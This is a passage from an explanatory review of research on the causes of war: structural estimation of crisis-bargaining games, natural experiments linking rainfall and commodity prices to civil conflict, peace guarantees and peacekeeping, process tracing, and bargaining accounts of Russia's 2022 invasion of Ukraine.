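*Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models* (Signorino and Yilmaz 2003) shows that more data would not help, because the regression assumes the wrong shape for the relationship between the factors and the outcome. A researcher could add squares and products of the factors to fit a more flexible curve, but wars are too rare to estimate many such terms. With six factors, adding them raises the number of quantities to estimate from 7 to 28, and adding cubic terms raises it to 84.

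Signorino and Yilmaz also simulated 2,000 datasets from a game like this one and tried to explain A's decision to attack. A regression showed no effect of B's payoff from war on that decision, while a statistical model built from the game recovered the true effect. This is only limited evidence against regression, because in the simulations A preferred war to B's surrender about half the time, so B's willingness to fight encouraged A to attack as often as it deterred A. If A always prefers surrender, as most real challengers presumably do, the regression should at least get the direction of the effect right. The rise and fall in the chance of war doesn't depend on A sometimes preferring war to surrender.

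### From outcomes back to payoffs

Estimation works backward from what happened to the values that would make it most probable. Suppose w is −1 for countries without a powerful ally, and the researcher wants to know how an alliance changes it. Of three countries with such an ally, A left two alone and fought a war with the third. If alliances make no difference, the probability of this record is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.22, or about 0.009. If an alliance raises w to 1, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.096. The record is roughly ten times as probable when w is 1, so 1 is the better estimate. A computer does the same for thousands of cases and many traits at once, trying values until it can't make the record any more probable.

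The two countries that A left alone count as evidence here, which reduces the selection effect that comes from comparing only crises.

Signorino used his method to re-examine the game in *War and Reason*, the book whose tests Walt had criticised for counting some failed predictions as successes. Structural estimation avoids that problem because it evaluates a model by the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. He found "at best modest empirical support" for the model. Signorino and Tarar (2006) also criticised research on deterrence, where scholars had tested theories about anticipating an opponent by using regressions that leave the anticipation out.

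### Learning from a challenge

In Signorino's approach, the random errors at one move contain no information about later moves, so the approach leaves out private information, one of the two main explanations of war. *Revealing Preferences* (Lewis and Schultz 2003) developed a way to estimate a crisis game in which each state knows things about its own payoffs that the other doesn't.

In their game, A can fight or back down if B resists, so B has to judge whether A is bluffing. Suppose 30 of 100 potential challengers would really fight, and all 30 make a challenge, as do 30 of the other 70. Once challenged, B should raise its estimate of the chance that A would fight from 30 to 50 per cent. A researcher who ignored this learning could mistake B's reasonable caution for a high cost of war. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises*, by Justin Esarey, Bumba Mukherjee and Will Moore (2008),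 offers another estimator that includes it.

Lewis and Schultz contributed a method more than a finding about why wars happen. They also drew attention to what researchers can't infer from outcomes alone. In the two-move game, suppose A challenges half the time and B resists half the time. These rates fit an A that would gain or lose 3 and an A that would gain or lose 1 equally well, because a challenge is worth nothing on average to either. To tell the two apart, researchers need something that changes how often B resists without changing A's payoffs, and they usually have to assume that a particular trait does this.

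### What audience costs do

Audience costs are the penalties a government suffers, usually at home, for backing down in a dispute. They could make threats believable, since a leader who would be punished for retreating has less reason to bluff. Most studies used a country's level of democracy as a stand-in for them. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), instead estimated a separate value for each country.

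In their game, two countries choose each month between peace, a crisis-level action such as a threat, and an attack. The more hostile choice determines the situation at the start of the next month, so either country can escalate alone, but both must choose peace for the next month to start peacefully. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent doesn't. Its payoffs also depend on things like trade, democracy and relative power. The data cover 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007, and about 95 per cent of the monthly observations were peaceful.

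Every country's estimated audience cost has the expected sign. Democracies have larger audience costs on average, but the rank correlation with the usual democracy score is only 0.18. Turkmenistan and Belarus have large audience costs, while those of Israel, India and South Korea are moderate. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give leaders more freedom when their country faces a long-standing rival. If the estimates are roughly right, many earlier studies used a poor measure of audience costs, as they did of power.

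They then calculated what would happen if one country's audience costs increased, counting each pair twice, once from each side:

| Predicted change | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| The country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The pair spends more time at peace | 65% |

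A country would start more disputes if losing one did it more harm, because its opponent would give way, expecting it to stand firm. Israel and Lebanon are an exception to the overall gain in peace. If Lebanon's audience costs were larger, both sides would start fewer disputes, but the disputes would last three or four months longer, and peace would become less likely.

Nobody observed any of these changes. They are predictions from the fitted game, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco call the exercise theoretical. The definition of audience costs is also very broad. In the game, they are whatever makes a country reluctant to back down first, so a government that cares intensely about a disputed border could look like one that fears its voters. (Historians who have searched particular crises for audience costs have found few clear examples.)

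Two other choices limit what we can learn about commitment problems from the estimates. The game fixes each pair's relative power at its average for the period, which rules out attacks to prevent a future decline. The researchers also assumed, rather than estimated, that countries value a benefit next month 90 per cent as much as one this month. At that rate, a benefit a year away is worth about 28 per cent as much as one today, which seems very impatient for a government worried about its rival's rise.

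### Armies that choose how hard to fight

The bargaining models discussed so far take each side's chance of winning as given, but countries decide how much effort to put into a war. Kenkel and Ramsay's 2016 slides, *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, add this decision to the familiar game in which A makes an offer and B accepts or fights. If they fight, each state chooses a level of effort, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, with each state's effort weighted by its effectiveness.

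Suppose two states have equally effective armies and the same cost of effort. In equilibrium, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on fighting and has an even chance of winning. If A's effort is nine times as effective as B's, A wins with probability 0.9 and each spends only 9 per cent, because more effort would make little difference. Fighting therefore uses up half the prize's value when the states are equal and 18 per cent when A has this advantage, besides the other costs of war. The balance of power had no effect on the risk of war in Gartzke's offer game, but it does here, because a war between equals is more expensive and so gives A reason to make a safer offer.

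Kenkel and Ramsay fitted the game to 2,295 disputes from 1816 to 2001 and found that the economic and political traits they examined had no discernible effect on states' ability or willingness to wage war. The published version, *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), finds instead that demographic and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness and that the type of government matters less. The published model also estimates audience costs and gives more attention to coalitions, whose members may leave the fighting to each other, so a coalition's power is not the sum of its members' power. The newer result deserves more weight, but the change shows how much such findings can depend on the model's details.

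The published paper also uses the model to examine the claim that earlier American entry would have made a substantial difference in both world wars, even if America's allies had responded by doing less. A regression can't easily answer this kind of question, because it doesn't model how the allies would have reacted. A structural model does, but its answer is only as believable as the reaction it assumes, and there is no record of an earlier American entry to check that against.

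In *Networks in Conflict* (2017), Michael König, Dominic Rohner, Mathias Thoenig and Fabrizio Zilibotti checked such reactions more directly by studying the many armed groups in the Second Congo War and its aftermath. In their model, a group's strength rises with its own fighting and that of its allies, and falls with that of its enemies. But two groups may fight more at the same time for some unrelated reason. König and his colleagues therefore used rainfall in the home areas of a group's allies and enemies to isolate the group's reaction, since rainfall changes how much those groups fight and is outside anyone's control.

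They found that a group fights more when its enemies fight more, and less when its allies fight more. They then used the estimates to predict how much violence would fall if particular groups disarmed, if outsiders cut off the supply of weapons, or if some enemies made peace. These predictions have a firmer basis than most in this literature, because the estimates come from changes in rainfall, which the groups didn't choose. But the predictions still depend on the groups responding to a peacekeeping operation as they did to rain. The study covers how intensely groups fight once a war has begun, so it can't explain why governments fail to settle beforehand.

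### Two explanations that fit equally well

The main objection to structural estimation is that its results are only as reliable as the assumed game. A researcher who assumes the wrong game will still get estimates, often precise ones.

In the two-move game, different payoffs can produce the same data. Suppose countries without an ally face a challenge 80 per cent of the time and resist 27 per cent of those challenges, while for countries with an ally the figures are 20 and 73 per cent. One explanation is that an alliance makes B more willing to fight but doesn't change A's payoffs, which are 3 if B yields and −3 in a war. Another is that the alliance also makes war worse for A, lowering its payoff from −0.3 to −2.6, and that A gets only 2 if B yields. Both explanations match all four figures, so no statistical test on these data could distinguish between them.

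Suppose a more defiant government takes power in a B without an ally and resists 73 per cent of challenges, while A's payoffs stay the same. Under the first explanation, A mostly stops challenging and the risk of war falls from 22 to 15 per cent. Under the second, A isn't much afraid of fighting a B that has no ally, so it still challenges 58 per cent of the time and the risk of war rises to 42 per cent. The two models fit the data identically but have opposite implications for whether to encourage the defiant government.

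Two real studies disagree in a similar way. In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015), Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang applied a game like Lewis and Schultz's to data from 1919 to 1939. They found that larger audience costs make countries less willing to risk a conflict, whereas Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that larger costs usually make countries start more disputes. The studies differ in the game, the period and the way they measure audience costs, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

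A technical assumption can determine what a finding seems to mean. Kenkel and Ramsay assumed that the hidden costs of war follow an exponential distribution, whose mean always equals its standard deviation. In their model, a pair of states with less uncertainty about costs must therefore also have lower costs on average. They concluded that states face less uncertainty about long-standing rivals, but the same estimate could mean that rivals mind war less.

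Fey and Ramsay note that scholars use different games to model a crisis. Some treat it as a contest of endurance, others as an endless exchange of offers, and others as a short series of threats and replies. Even scholars who use the same single-offer game may disagree about whether the uncertainty is about the costs of war or the odds of winning it.

### Choosing between games

Defenders of structural estimation can reply that ordinary regressions also rest on strong assumptions, which are less explicit. Signorino and Yilmaz call the standard regression a straitjacket for this reason. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help researchers choose which game to use.

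It is better to check the fitted model against data held back from the estimation, though this won't necessarily show that the model assumes the wrong game. The two explanations of the alliance figures would predict a new set of similar countries equally well. Their predictions differ only in a case such as the defiant government, where one predicts war 15 per cent of the time and the other 42 per cent. The held-back data need to include a change for which the rival models make different predictions, and a random selection of old disputes may not contain one.

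Researchers can also compare rival models case by case. Kevin Clarke proposed counting the cases in which one model gave the observed outcome a higher probability than the other. If the models are equally good, each should do so in about half the cases. A model that does so in 60 of 100 independent cases is probably better, because an equally good model would reach 60 or more only about 3 per cent of the time. The better of the two may still be a bad model. Signorino and Yilmaz suggest first using flexible methods that assume no particular game to find the shape of the relationship between the variables, and then building a game that could explain it. Researchers would then need to test that game on new data.

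Even if the game is right, its payoffs can also be hard to estimate because the same payoffs can produce more than one equilibrium. For example, two neighbours might each attack if they expected an attack and stay peaceful if they expected peace. A researcher who sees them fighting can't tell whether they have low costs of war or just expected to be attacked. Lewis and Schultz's game can also have several equilibria, and the usual methods of estimating it don't account for this.

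In their study of audience costs, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco used the data to infer which equilibrium each pair of countries was in. They estimated the countries' expectations along with their payoffs, and required the two to be consistent. This adds 18 quantities to estimate for every pair, so observing each pair for longer helps more than adding pairs. They also had to assume that each pair stayed in the same equilibrium for all fifteen years, which is a strong assumption for countries like North and South Korea, whose relations changed considerably over the period.

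Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco returned to the problem in *Estimating Signaling Games in International Relations* (2021), where they simulated crises with known payoffs and tried to recover those payoffs from the data. The standard methods often failed, however much data they had, even when the true payoffs allowed only one equilibrium. This happens because the computer has to try many other payoffs during its search, and some of those allow several equilibria. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco proposed three methods that did better and applied them to economic sanctions. They found that leaders with very low or very high audience costs threaten sanctions more than those in between, a pattern the standard methods had missed. This is evidence that some earlier structural estimates are wrong because of the estimation method, not the choice of game, and that researchers can fix this part of the problem.

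## What do civil wars show about causes?

Thirty-eight civil conflicts began in sub-Saharan Africa between 1981 and 1999, about four times the number of great-power wars in the past two centuries. With that many cases, researchers can look for the causes of conflict without first assuming a game-theoretic model.

Most of this research is about income. Poor countries have more civil wars, but that doesn't show that poverty causes them. War makes countries poorer, and people who expect a war may stop investing before it starts. A corrupt government could also cause both the poverty and the rebellion.

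### Rain as a natural experiment

A natural experiment avoids these problems by using an event that the people involved didn't control. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall in 41 African countries. Farmers in the median country irrigated only 1 per cent of cropland, so a dry year hurt the whole economy.

The method, called instrumental variables, combines two relationships. In the study's data, a 20 per cent fall in rainfall from one year to the next lowers economic growth by about 1 percentage point and raises the risk of civil conflict in the following year by about 2.4 points. If rain affects conflict only through the economy, a lost point of growth must raise the risk by roughly 2.4 points. The full calculation gives 2.55 points. At that rate, a five-point fall in growth raises the risk by more than 12 points, compared with an average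 risk of 27 per cent. A conflict is counted if it reaches the Uppsala threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year. An ordinary regression on the same data finds no clear relationship between growth and conflict.

That is a very large effect, but the estimate is very uncertain. For a five-point fall in growth, the usual margin of error runs from about 2 to 24 points. Even this range may be too narrow, because rainfall predicts growth only weakly. By a common rule of thumb, the test statistic for that relationship should be at least 10, and here it is 4.5.

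The method also assumes that rain affects conflict only through economic growth. But heavy rain might block roads and keep armies apart, or a heatwave might make people more aggressive. Miguel and colleagues found no link between rainfall and the usable road network, and argued that any effect of heat on people's mood would have faded by the following year. They also checked whether next year's rain predicts this year's growth, which would have suggested a problem, and found that it doesn't. They concede that they can't rule out every other route.

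### Drought, or the end of a wet spell?

Ciccone (2011), in a comment also called *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to how the earlier paper measured rainfall. Suppose a country normally gets 1,000 millimetres of rain a year, and gets 1,300 in 1990 and 1,000 in 1991. Rainfall fell by 23 per cent in 1991, but there was no drought. Because wet years are usually followed by ordinary ones, a measure based on yearly changes can't distinguish a drought from a return to normal rainfall.

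When Ciccone used the amount of rain in each year instead, he found that conflicts were more likely to break out two years after heavy rain. Rain in the year before a conflict made no clear difference, although that is the year when a drought should have mattered. In data extended to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict. His companion paper, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, shows that methods not designed for temporary shocks can make bad economic years seem to raise the risk of war even when they lower it.

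In *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel and Satyanath (2011) replied that their question had been about income, not rain. When they used the amount of rain instead of its yearly change to predict growth, they still found that slow growth led to conflict, but the estimate fell from 2.55 to 1.9 and narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. They also defended using yearly changes, since people may react to losing what they recently had. If so, rain last year and rain the year before should have equal and opposite effects on conflict. Their estimates were −0.115 and +0.110, but neither is precise enough to distinguish from zero, so this is weak support.

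They had a better answer about the later data, which was that rainfall stopped predicting African growth after 1999. Finding no link between rainfall and conflict in those years therefore doesn't show whether income affects conflict.

Miguel and Satyanath also pointed out that both the rainfall records and the conflict records had been revised, and that results from one version don't always hold in the next, even for the same years. This seems more damaging to the original study than the argument about wet years, because even a clever design doesn't make an effect secure if it can disappear when someone updates the records.

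### Coffee, oil and wages

Changes in world prices also cause income shocks. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) studies Colombia, where the government, guerrillas and paramilitaries had been fighting for decades. The paper distinguishes two effects of a rise in income. Higher wages give people more to lose by joining an armed group (the opportunity cost effect). Higher income from something that armed groups can seize gives them more to fight for (the rapacity effect).

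Coffee takes a lot of labour to produce and oil takes little, so the two effects should show up in different places. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, violence increased more in municipalities that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, violence increased more in the oil region. Dube and Vargas also found that falling coffee prices lowered wages and rising oil prices increased municipal revenue, as the two explanations require. The pattern held in six other sectors.

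This is stronger evidence than the rainfall study provides, because it compares places under the same national government and checks the steps between the price and the violence. Miguel and colleagues couldn't check such steps, and said their result fitted two explanations equally well: a bad year might make it easier for rebels to recruit, or it might leave the state too weak to stop them.

Evidence from many countries was much less encouraging. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman 2014) found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts broke out, even when the changes were large and the countries fragile. Rising prices were associated with slightly shorter and less deadly wars. That contradicts the theory that richer states are more tempting to capture, but it fits the idea that governments use the extra revenue to fight rebels, or that fewer people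 want to keep fighting. In an earlier draft (2011), Bazzi and Blattman suspected that errors and a preference for publishing positive results had distorted the whole literature.

The answers differ partly because a national average can hide opposite effects. McGuirk and Burke (2017), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, found that in food-producing areas, higher food prices reduce fighting over territory but increase fighting over the food and income produced there. *Food fights*, IGC's summary of this research, reports that higher prices also increase large-scale conflict in cities, where people buy food instead of selling it. A country with both farms and cities could show no overall change in violence while violence moved from one to the other.

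*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) reviewed 46 natural experiments on prices and conflict and found no average effect across all commodities. Higher oil prices increased conflict and higher farm prices reduced it, though the farm result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed the true effect to vary between studies. Some of that variation makes sense. In one study, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations, which need fewer workers than small farms do. Blair and colleagues also tested for publication bias and found no sign of it.

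### The same data with fixed weights

The most recent study, *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025), re-examines whether prices affect the outbreak of full-scale civil wars, which kill at least 1,000 people in battle in a year. Ciccone reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 countries from 1957 to 2007. Their index combined the prices of each country's exports, and they updated each product's weight as the country's exports changed.

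Suppose coffee makes up 80 per cent of a country's exports and cotton 20 per cent, and coffee sells for 200 and cotton for 100. The average price, weighted by export share, is 180. If unrest in the coffee region then cuts coffee's share to 50 per cent, the average falls to 150, although no world price has changed. A researcher would record a price shock that the unrest had caused. Bazzi and Blattman used export shares from earlier years, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because political trouble can disrupt exports well before a war begins.

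Ciccone therefore kept each country's weights fixed. A rise in farm prices of one standard deviation over three years then lowers the risk that a civil war breaks out by about 30 per cent, and by about 60 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa since 1980. With changing weights, the estimates are generally less than half as large and not statistically significant.

This is a good reason to doubt that prices have no effect, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. The estimates from both kinds of index have the same sign, and their margins of error overlap. Ciccone's result for the whole period and all countries also disappears if he follows only each country's main farm export. Still, he did more than anyone to undermine the rainfall result, which makes it notable that he now finds evidence for the same link between farm incomes and peace.

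### Why doesn't a bad year lead to a deal?

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of income would not solve the central puzzle of bargaining theory. After a poor harvest, people give up less income by fighting, and this lower opportunity cost explains why a young man might join a militia. But fighting still destroys something, so the government and the militia's leaders should still prefer a settlement. Opportunity cost alone doesn't explain why they don't agree on terms.

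A second difficulty is that when a country becomes poorer, people give up less by fighting, but the winner also gets less. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel argue in *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (2009) that the timing resolves this. People who fight give up mostly this year's income, because soldiers can't work in the fields, while the prize includes income for many years to come. A temporary fall in income therefore reduces what they give up but leaves most of the prize intact.

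A simplified version shows how this can lead to war. Two equally strong groups divide what the country produces. If either attacks, the fighting destroys half of this year's output, and the winner takes the rest and everything the country produces later. The attacker wins with probability 0.52.

In a normal year the country produces 1, and future output is worth 10. A group that attacks can expect 0.52 × (0.5 + 10) = 5.46. Each group needs at least that much to stay peaceful, and an equal division of the total gives each of them 5.5, so they don't fight. The other cases work the same way:

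| Situation | Output this year | Future output | Value of attacking | Equal share under peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1 | 10 | 5.46 | 5.50 | Peace |
| One bad year | 0.7 | 10 | 5.38 | 5.35 | War |
| Permanently poorer | 0.7 | 7 | 3.82 | 3.85 | Peace |
| Richer future expected | 1 | 13 | 7.02 | 7.00 | War |

No other division would prevent war in the bad year, because each group would demand more than half. The permanently poor country stays at peace, even though its output this year is the same as that of the country with a bad harvest. Expecting to become rich, perhaps because of an oil discovery, can be as dangerous as a drought.

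War happens here because neither side can promise not to exploit the advantage of striking first. This is the commitment problem behind pre-emptive war, and a bad year makes it harder to solve. If attacking first gave no advantage, each group would win half the time and could expect only 5.18 from a war, so they would stay at peace even in a bad year.

Powell places this model in the same family as his own work on shifting power, where a bad year causes trouble by leaving the government short of money rather than by making fighting cheap. Suppose a rebel group expects to become weaker and would need 0.8 today to make up for what it loses by waiting. A government with 1 to spend can pay that. A government with 0.7 can't, and nobody would believe its promise to pay the rest next year.

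Private information can produce the same result. In the offer game used earlier to explain Gartzke's argument, B's cost of war could be anything up to 0.4. Reducing A's cost from 0.1 to 0.05 in that game raises the chance of war from 37.5 per cent to about 44 per cent. A study showing that income shocks cause conflict is consistent with all three models.

Researchers would need more than data on rainfall or prices to tell the two models apart. They could compare bad years in places where a surprise attack is easy and places where it is hard, since this difference should matter only in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. They could also study emergency loans to governments. In Powell's model, a loan should help because the government can then pay the rebels. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, money that would survive the fighting only adds to the prize.

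The existing evidence poses a problem for the simplest version of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument. Ciccone notes that droughts are temporary, while changes in commodity prices tend to last. The model therefore predicts that rain has a clear effect on fighting and prices a smaller one, but the evidence is now stronger for prices. One possible explanation, which nobody has shown to be correct, is that a fall in coffee prices reduces wages more than it reduces the value of what the armed groups want, such as government revenue or drug routes. Even a lasting fall would then make fighting relatively more attractive.

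Edward Miguel, who worked on the rainfall study, and Christopher Blattman complained about this gap between theory and evidence in their survey *Civil War* (2010). Most statistical work on civil war wasn't derived from a formal model, and few studies had tested the models based on private information or commitment problems. They thought more comparisons of countries would be useful only if those comparisons could distinguish between rival explanations. Ashworth and his co-authors want the design and the model to isolate the same change. By that standard, these studies test a claim about income, not bargaining.

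### Who can guarantee a peace settlement?

Powell's point that private information can't easily explain very long wars applies especially to civil wars. He cites Fearon's figures, which show that a quarter of civil wars last at least ten years and a tenth last more than 25. But he calls his focus on commitment problems a research "bet", because some models with private information can also produce long delays.

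Barbara Walter tested the commitment explanation more directly in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). When two states make peace, both can keep their armies, but after a civil war the rebels usually have to disarm and live under a government that was recently trying to kill them.

Suppose the rebels could get 0.3 of the prize by fighting on, and the government offers them 0.4. After they disarm, they could get only 0.05 by force, so the government would gain 0.35 by breaking its word. The rebels know this and keep fighting, although both sides would prefer the deal. An outside power can solve the problem if it would make the government lose more than 0.35 for cheating. If there is only a 50% chance that it would act, the loss must be more than 0.7.

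Walter looked at 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held serious negotiations in 17 of them and reached a lasting settlement in only eight, or 20 per cent of the total. In the same period, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation. Civil war negotiations succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement, whatever the sides' goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did.

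The evidence on outside guarantees is much closer to a test of the bargaining model than the studies of income are, because a guarantee mainly addresses the commitment problem. The contrast with wars between states also fits the model, since states don't have to disarm.

But Walter had few cases, and nobody assigned the guarantees at random. Foreign governments don't like sending soldiers into a war that is about to restart. If they offer to enforce a deal only when both sides already seem determined to keep it, the guarantee will look decisive even if it makes no difference.

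Research on peacekeeping shows that selection can also work the other way. Suppose there are 50 fragile settlements, which fail 60 per cent of the time without help, and 50 solid ones, which fail 10 per cent of the time. Peacekeepers halve both risks, but they go to 40 of the fragile settlements and only ten of the solid ones. War then returns in 25 per cent of places with peacekeepers and 20 per cent of places without them, so someone who compared only these two figures would wrongly conclude that peacekeepers cause wars.

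Virginia Page Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases. After adjusting for this, she estimated that they cut the risk of another war by more than half. In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti compared conflicts that had a United Nations (UN) mission with similar ones that didn't. Missions sent after a war made the peace last longer, but missions sent during a war did not clearly help to end it. This supports only part of Walter's argument. Outsiders seem able to help former enemies keep a deal, but it is less clear that outsiders help enemies reach one.

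Adjusting for known differences can't remove selection based on things that only the peacekeepers' governments knew. Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek used something closer to a natural experiment in *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (2020). African countries take turns on the UN Security Council, and more peacekeepers go to the places that the current members favour. Because the rotation doesn't depend on how any particular war is going, researchers can use it, much like rainfall, to estimate the peacekeepers' effect. Carnegie and Mikulaschek found that the additional peacekeepers helped protect civilians. The same approach could in principle test whether peacekeepers make settlements more likely.

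A guarantee is also a promise, and the guarantor may break it. The UN sent peacekeepers to Rwanda to support a 1993 peace agreement, then withdrew most of them in April 1994, after the genocide had begun. Researchers who record only whether there was a guarantee will miss whether the two sides believed it.

Some scholars infer from bargaining theory that it may be better to let one side win if the problem is that the sides can't trust each other's promises. A defeated enemy has no army left, so the victor need not make promises to it. In her review, *Bargaining Theory, Civil War Outcomes, and War Recurrence*, Caroline Hartzell finds that a growing number of tests cast doubt on this advice, and she concludes that a theory designed for wars between states has limits when applied to civil wars.

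One such limit may be the assumption that a defeated side disappears. The winning army can go home after a war between states, but the winner of a civil war has to govern the people who supported the losers, and they have no more reason than before to trust it. If they form a new rebel group ten years later, the commitment problem may have outlasted the organisation that lost the war. Most datasets can't show whether this happened, because they record who won and whether fighting resumed, but not what the victors promised or whether anyone believed them.

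## What can the study of a single war establish?

Letters, minutes and memoirs sometimes show what leaders promised and whether anyone believed them, information that datasets on war leave out. Reading these sources takes so long that a researcher can usually cover only one war or a few. In the method political scientists call process tracing, the researcher works out which steps must have linked a proposed cause to the outcome, then checks whether each step happened and in what order.

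A war is preventive only if the attacker's leaders expected their country to grow weaker, thought their rival would take advantage of this, doubted any promise that it wouldn't, and attacked before the shift in power was complete. A statistical study usually checks only whether expected shifts are correlated with wars.

### Fitting a model to one history

An "analytic narrative" checks the steps of a formal model against a single history. The name comes from *Analytic Narratives* (1998), a book by Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast. Weingast's chapter is about the American Civil War. For decades Congress had kept the numbers of slave and free states roughly equal, so the slave states could block hostile laws in the Senate. Once free states gained a majority in 1850, northern promises to leave slavery alone became harder to believe.

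Elster (2000), in *Rational Choice History*, objected that such accounts fit the model to the story afterwards. Green and Shapiro had made a similar complaint about rational choice theory in general. Elster also criticised the book for assuming that people act rationally and for treating groups as single actors. In *Analytic Narratives Revisited* (2000), Bates, Greif and colleagues defended their use of rational choice theory to study big events that don't recur.

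Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine (2016), in *Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models*, think that anyone who criticises an assumption as unrealistic should show that a more realistic one would change the model's conclusions. They answer the charge that a model was fitted to a war afterwards by arguing that it has implications for much more than the outcome, such as what leaders feared and which options they took seriously. A researcher can check these implications against evidence that played no part in building the model. The most useful evidence is whatever the main rival explanation would not predict. Hein Goemans and William Spaniel (2016) also argue for combining formal models with process tracing.

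Such standards matter because political scientists often pair formal models with qualitative evidence. Lorentzen and colleagues found 182 articles with formal models of international or comparative politics published in six journals between 2006 and 2013. Seventy per cent included some evidence, and more than half of those used qualitative evidence, which took up two and a half pages on average.

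### What a document can prove

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that fear of decline caused a particular war. If it did, a search of the archives has a 60 per cent chance of turning up a private document in which a leader expresses that fear. If it didn't, the chance is 20 per cent, because leaders also worry about decline when they fight for other reasons. Finding such a document raises the probability that fear of decline caused the war from 50 to 75 per cent. Finding none lowers it to 33 per cent.

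If most of the archives are closed, the two chances might be 6 and 2 per cent. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only to 49 per cent. Even a dramatic public speech may be nearly useless as evidence if the leader would have given it whatever the real motive was.

A single case can favour one model over another, as Germany's decision in January 1917 to resume unrestricted submarine warfare shows. The decision risked bringing the United States into the First World War. In a model by Hein Goemans and Mark Fey, leaders who would lose office after anything less than a decisive victory take gambles that are bad for their country. Suppose one strategy offers a 10 per cent chance of decisive victory and a 60 per cent chance of a tolerable compromise, while another offers a 20 per cent chance of each. Such leaders prefer the second strategy, even though the first may be better for the country.

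Goemans and Fey found speeches and reports in which German leaders worried that they might lose their positions unless the peace was rewarding enough. Lorentzen and colleagues note that a government without such worries would have been a useless case, because it would have left no evidence to distinguish this model from its rivals. But there is also evidence for a rival explanation. In December 1916 the head of the German naval staff promised that submarines would force Britain to make peace within five months. Leaders who believed him could have thought the campaign would benefit Germany, not just themselves.

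Researchers can dispute even basic measurements in a well-documented war. In his study of the Korean War, Branislav Slantchev measures the balance of power by the number of troops in the area. China had almost 70 per cent of them in September 1950 and as little as 57 per cent in October, which implies that a clear Chinese threat would have stopped the American advance in September but not in October. Lorentzen and colleagues show that if we count China's whole army, the threat should also have worked in October. If we allow for American tanks and aircraft, it might not have worked even in September.

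### Why did Russia invade Ukraine?

*The bargaining framework and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Wolford, 2024) introduces a *Conflict Management and Peace Science* symposium on the full-scale war that began in February 2022. Wolford argues that bargaining theory helps researchers identify possible mechanisms in a historical case and rule some of them out. He distinguishes "costly war" mechanisms, such as private information and commitment problems, from "costly peace", in which peace is itself expensive, for instance because deterring a rival takes so many weapons.

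*Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Smith 2024) argues that the logic of preventive war helps explain decisions in both Moscow and Kyiv, and that it exposes flaws in the claim that NATO provoked the invasion.

In *Crisis bargaining, domestic politics and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, De Vogel and Sun (2024) ask whether Russian politics could explain the invasion. They conclude that war was unlikely to strengthen Vladimir Putin at home, though it stood to enrich him and some domestic groups. They think the evidence better fits two other explanations, that Putin thought Ukraine was bluffing or that he expected the fighting to make Ukrainian politics more pro-Russian.

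Each explanation implies that some observation would count against it:

| Explanation | What would count against it | Does that evidence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia feared that Ukraine would become harder to coerce | Private records in which Russian leaders expected Ukraine to stay weak | None is public, but Russia's records are closed. |
| Russia feared that Ukraine would join NATO | Russia refusing a deal that kept Ukraine out | Possibly. Reuters reported such a refusal, and the Kremlin denied it. |
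| Putin thought Ukraine was bluffing | Russian plans for a long war against determined resistance | No. The plans were for a quick victory. |
| Putin expected a friendlier government in Kyiv | No Russian plan for who would govern Ukraine | No. Britain said in January 2022 that Russia was considering a former Ukrainian MP as leader. |
| Putin wanted to strengthen his position at home | Little prospect that a war would do so | Yes, on de Vogel and Sun's account. |
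| Peace required Russia to spend too much on arms | Military spending that Russia could easily sustain | Mostly. Russia spent about 4 per cent of its national income on the military in 2021, a smaller share than in 2016. |

Some positive evidence supports the first explanation. William Burns, then director of the CIA, travelled to Moscow in November 2021 and later said he had found Putin and his advisers convinced that the window for dominating Ukraine was closing. In his speech on the day of the invasion, Putin said a clash with Russia's enemies was only a matter of time, but this is weaker evidence than Burns's account because Putin had to justify the war whatever his motive.

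The reported refusal in the table comes from a September 2022 Reuters article, which cited three people close to the Russian leadership. They said that Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak told him as the war began that Ukraine had provisionally agreed to stay out of NATO, but Putin went ahead anyway. If the report is true, the prospect of NATO membership is unlikely to have caused the war by itself. The report is weaker evidence against the commitment explanation, since Putin may not have trusted Ukraine to keep its promise.

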